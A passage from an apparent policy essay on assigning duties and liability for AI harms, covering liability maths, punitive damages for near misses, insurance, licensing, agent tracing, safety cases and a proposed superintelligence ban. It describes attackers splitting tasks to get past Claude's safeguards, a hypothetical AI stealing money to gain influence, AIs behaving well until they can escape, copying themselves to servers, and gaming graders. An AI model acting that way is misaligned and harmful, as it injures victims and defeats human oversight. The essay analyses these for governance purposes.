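Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that much of the defence against misuse belongs outside the model. In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, they point out that whether an output is dangerous often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, an email asking an employee to open an attachment is harmless unless the attachment contains malware. The model may not have access to the attachment, but the employer's email scanner can check it.

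The 2025 espionage campaign supports them, since the attackers got past Claude's training by dividing the work into tasks that looked innocent. Brown could divide up his bank robbery in the same way. If a developer made its model refuse every task that might form part of a crime, the model would be useless to the bank's own security team.

Their argument is weaker when the AI does more of the work. An agent that chooses the target, writes the email and builds the attachment has most of the information that the email model lacked. In the power-seeking theft, the AI may be the only party that knows what the theft is for. Outsiders can still block suspicious behaviour, but they cannot correct the aim that led to it.

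Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, places more responsibility on developers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, doubt that developers can prevent harm from superintelligence. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. In their view, no developer can fulfil a duty to build superintelligence safely, so governments have to stop developers from building it.

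Narayanan and Kapoor reject this picture of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people to keep control of advanced AI, much as they have with other powerful technologies. The two sides therefore disagree about duties largely because they disagree about how capable AI will be. A bank's security team can defend well against an AI about as skilled as a human hacker, but would struggle against one that could find flaws faster than the team could repair them.

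### Design choices behind workplace incidents

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often harm from AI at work begins with developers' design choices. They started with 1,256 reported incidents, used a language model to pick out those that happened at work, and matched 214 of them to particular job tasks. They also asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI should be like for such tasks, for example whether it should be practical or imaginative. The language model then judged from news reports how each AI had behaved and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had behaved in the opposite way.

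In 179 of the 214 incidents (84%), an AI trait that workers didn't want contributed to the harm. The researchers call this misalignment, by which they mean a poor match with workers' preferences rather than an AI with its own aims. Many incidents involved more than one task, so there were 378 mismatched tasks in all. The researchers attribute 74% of these to developers, although their count of 293 tasks is 78%.

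That figure is weaker evidence of deliberate design than it sounds. The researchers attributed a mismatch to developers if the developers they surveyed preferred a different trait from the one workers preferred. Those developers may not have built any of the systems involved, so the survey shows developers' general preferences rather than the decisions made in a particular case.

In Amazon's Flex programme, software dismissed delivery drivers mainly for lateness, even when traffic or bad weather had delayed them. An engineer told a journalist that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits far outweighed "the collateral damage". The drivers had no control over the software, but Amazon had developed and deployed it and could have prevented many wrongful dismissals by having a person review each dismissal.

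Even when a tool has a design fault, the developer isn't always the party that could most easily prevent the harm. In another incident, a South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius AI, which invented court cases that ended up in an urgent filing. The developer should have built a more accurate tool, but a lawyer could have found the problem by looking up the cases. Users can reasonably carry a duty to check a tool's output when checking is quick and they know how. Brown had no comparable way to check the aims of the AI he was talking to.

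### Why liability deters catastrophe poorly

The threat of having to pay for a harm can enforce a duty only if the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

A developer that cared only about money would refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though that would prevent $100 billion of expected harm. But it could pay full damages for a $5 million bank theft, so liability would give it a reason to spend up to the expected loss on preventing the theft.

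Lawyers call a company *judgement-proof* if it doesn't have enough assets to compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests asking whether leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. The developer worth $100 billion would pass that test and still be unable to pay for 99% of the harm from the catastrophe. Its managers would have another reason to avoid the catastrophe, since it might kill them too, but most of the harm would fall on other people.

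In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil identifies a second weakness. Under existing American law, victims normally have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and not building the AI doesn't count as one.

Weil would apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. They could treat training an unpredictable AI the same way. But Zonda lost money and nobody was hurt, so the bank might need a new law to benefit from this rule.

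### Charging for near misses

Strict liability doesn't help if the developer is bankrupt or everyone is dead. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before the catastrophe happens. If an AI causes a smaller harm that reveals such a risk, a court would award punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation, with the amount based on how much worse the harm could have been.

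The power-seeking theft, for example, cost the bank only a few million dollars, but it revealed an AI that sought influence and would break the law to get it. Weil points out in Noema that a system more aware of its situation might behave well until it could escape human control, so the developer was lucky that this one acted early. The theft that a human ordered would justify much smaller punitive damages, or none, unless it showed that criminals could use the same model for something far worse.

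Two thefts of the same amount could therefore lead to very different payments, depending on their cause. A court would need good evidence of why the AI robbed the bank, but the developer holds most of that evidence and would have a reason to say that the AI had only misunderstood Brown.

The developer's limited wealth is still a problem. Suppose that, as well as its 1% risk of catastrophe, the developer has a 10% chance of causing a near miss first. Bankrupting it for the near miss would raise its expected liability from $1 billion to $11 billion, still far below the expected harm of $100 billion. Closing the gap would take $990 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, which the developer doesn't have.

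The method works better for smaller risks. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $1 billion. Punitive damages of $9.9 billion for the near miss would then be enough, and the developer could pay them.

Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, a developer could block its AI from every bank's website but leave its tendency to seek influence unchanged. Replying to readers with similar worries, Weil said that punitive damages should apply only if the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. He conceded that his proposal would not work well against dangers that give few warnings. One reader worried that an AI company could gain control of the future before a court finished hearing the case.

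American law would have to change to allow this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing the sum on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Legislatures could also announce the rule in advance, which matters if AI develops too quickly for early cases to get through the courts.

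Even then, liability would miss some dangers. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, lists several:

- **Races.** A company that publishes its methods may help rivals catch up and push the leaders to take less care, but no court could sensibly hold it liable for everything that followed.
- **Foreign developers.** A court may be unable to collect from a company whose assets are abroad.
- **Governments.** The law shields many governments from claims, and officials respond more to politics than to damages.
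- **Safety research.** Every developer benefits from a discovery about safety, so each has too little reason to pay for it.

Weil thinks liability should be the main way to govern AI because it directly addresses the problem of companies taking the profits while other people bear the risk. His paper *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, but he would make companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, so regulators would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

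### Insurance and licences

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. This would give part of the decision to a company that doesn't share the developer's enthusiasm for the model.

But insurers can pay only so much too. If a policy covers at most $20 billion, a 1% risk of catastrophe has an expected cost to the insurer of $200 million, whether the harm would be $20 billion or $10 trillion. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to distinguish between them. Insurers also have no record of past superintelligences to base a price on. Compulsory insurance is a good way to make developers careful about bank thefts, but it would price the risk of human extinction poorly.

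Licensing doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay, because a company needs permission before it acts. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval to deploy an advanced AI system.

Approval at deployment would have come too late for Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A licence would also have to cover training and internal testing. Regulators would need to know as much about the model as its developer does, which is difficult from outside the company. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations to check safety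 practices and report incidents.

### Agents with no identifiable owner

All these remedies need someone to sue, insure or license. When the attack on Hugging Face began, the company could see what the agents were doing but not whose they were. It had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the two companies made the connection only after each had started its own investigation.

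Chocron and colleagues tested how well their method of planting content for an agent to read would find the right account in such cases. They planted five features at a time and counted a session (a single run of an agent) as a match if its records contained most of them. They also tested the method against an evasive owner who knew the full list of possible features, but not which five were in use, and rewrote any that appeared.

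| What the agent was doing | Right session found | Right session found despite rewriting | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 97% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 96% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Attacking test websites | 96% | 71% | 3.6% |

If 1,000 unrelated web sessions were active at the time, the search would wrongly match about 106 of them. Requiring all five features would reduce this to about 20, but the search would then find the right session only 86% of the time. The method is better for producing a list of suspects than for proving who was responsible. Using nine features in conversations made evasion harder, and the search still found 85% of the right sessions after rewriting.

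A newer project would identify agents before anything goes wrong. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, describes the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched in November 2026. It is meant to let people check who is behind an agent, as domain names and security certificates do for websites. This would help when an honest company's agent misbehaves. But criminals have little reason to register their agents truthfully, so the service would help against them only if banks and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents.

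Neither method covers an agent that runs its own copy of a model on a private computer. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents because no outside company has records of what they read. Lopez imagines one called Lucy, which moves money into a wallet that only it controls, and copies itself to a rented server. He writes that nobody has documented an AI like this yet, but that no current technology would prevent one.

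The AI in the power-seeking theft had already put the money in its own accounts, so it would only need to copy itself to become like Lucy. If it still relied on a model hosted by a company, tracing would lead to an account that belonged to the AI. The bank would have nobody behind that account to sue, but the hosting company could close it, which would make the company the cheapest avoider of the next theft. If the AI ran its own copy of the model, the company renting out the server might be the only one able to switch it off. Requiring such companies to respond quickly to reports of attacks would therefore be useful even if they had done nothing to cause the theft.

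This would not help much if an AI had copied itself to thousands of servers in different countries. Such a system is easiest to stop before it can copy itself, while its developer still controls every computer it runs on.

### Safety cases and capability limits

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for developers to justify continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models by writing structured safety documents before they continue. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

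A safety case puts the duty on the developer. It assumes that the developer can still stop the training run and that the evidence of the model's safety is reliable. The second assumption is fair for a weak model but doubtful for a superintelligence, which could recognise a test and behave well until the test was over.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes what should happen if an argument like this proves wrong. One measure is a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone must first notice the problem and give the order, so the system would be more useful against a theft that takes hours than against the machines Wiener described, which act too fast for people to intervene. It also cannot halt a copy of the model running on somebody else's computer.

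On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under their two principles, the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

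They would apply the limits even to an AI with no unwanted aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits can be set without knowing whether a future disaster would come from an order, a bad instruction or the AI's own aims, because limiting capability reduces the harm each could do.

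OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score means better predictions. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't.

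Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks the main aim should be to prevent AI from repeatedly building better AI without human oversight. He also argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

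His objection about reinforcement learning is especially serious for the power-seeking theft. The proposed measure covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and o3 became more inclined to please its grader during that stage. A company could stay below the limit on perplexity while making its model much better at pursuing goals, including goals nobody wanted it to have.

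Both companies assume that developers can still act and will do so before they lose control. Shared limits would make this easier, because a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But a voluntary agreement fails if one company breaks it, so a government that can bind them all may be best placed to prevent a race.

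### Banning superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would put the duty on the state. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

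The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so it would ban an obedient superintelligence as well as one with its own aims. This avoids the difficult task of telling the two apart. But "match" and "broad range" are vague, and prosecutors could arguably apply them to systems far short of superintelligence.

The penalties partly solve the problem of companies that cannot pay for a catastrophe. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Both penalties would apply to an attempt, so a court could impose them while it still had the power to. A manager who might accept a 1% risk of bankrupting the company could be much less willing to risk prison.

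Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it did pass, the agency would still have to find secret projects, and American law could not stop a foreign government from building a superintelligence. The sponsors would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls.

The bill also tasks the agency with supervising the destruction of any superintelligence if somebody breaks the ban. The agency could do this if the system were still confined to computers that people controlled. If it had already escaped and copied itself, officials would be trying to destroy a system that was better than they were at planning, hacking and persuasion, and had good reason to stop them.
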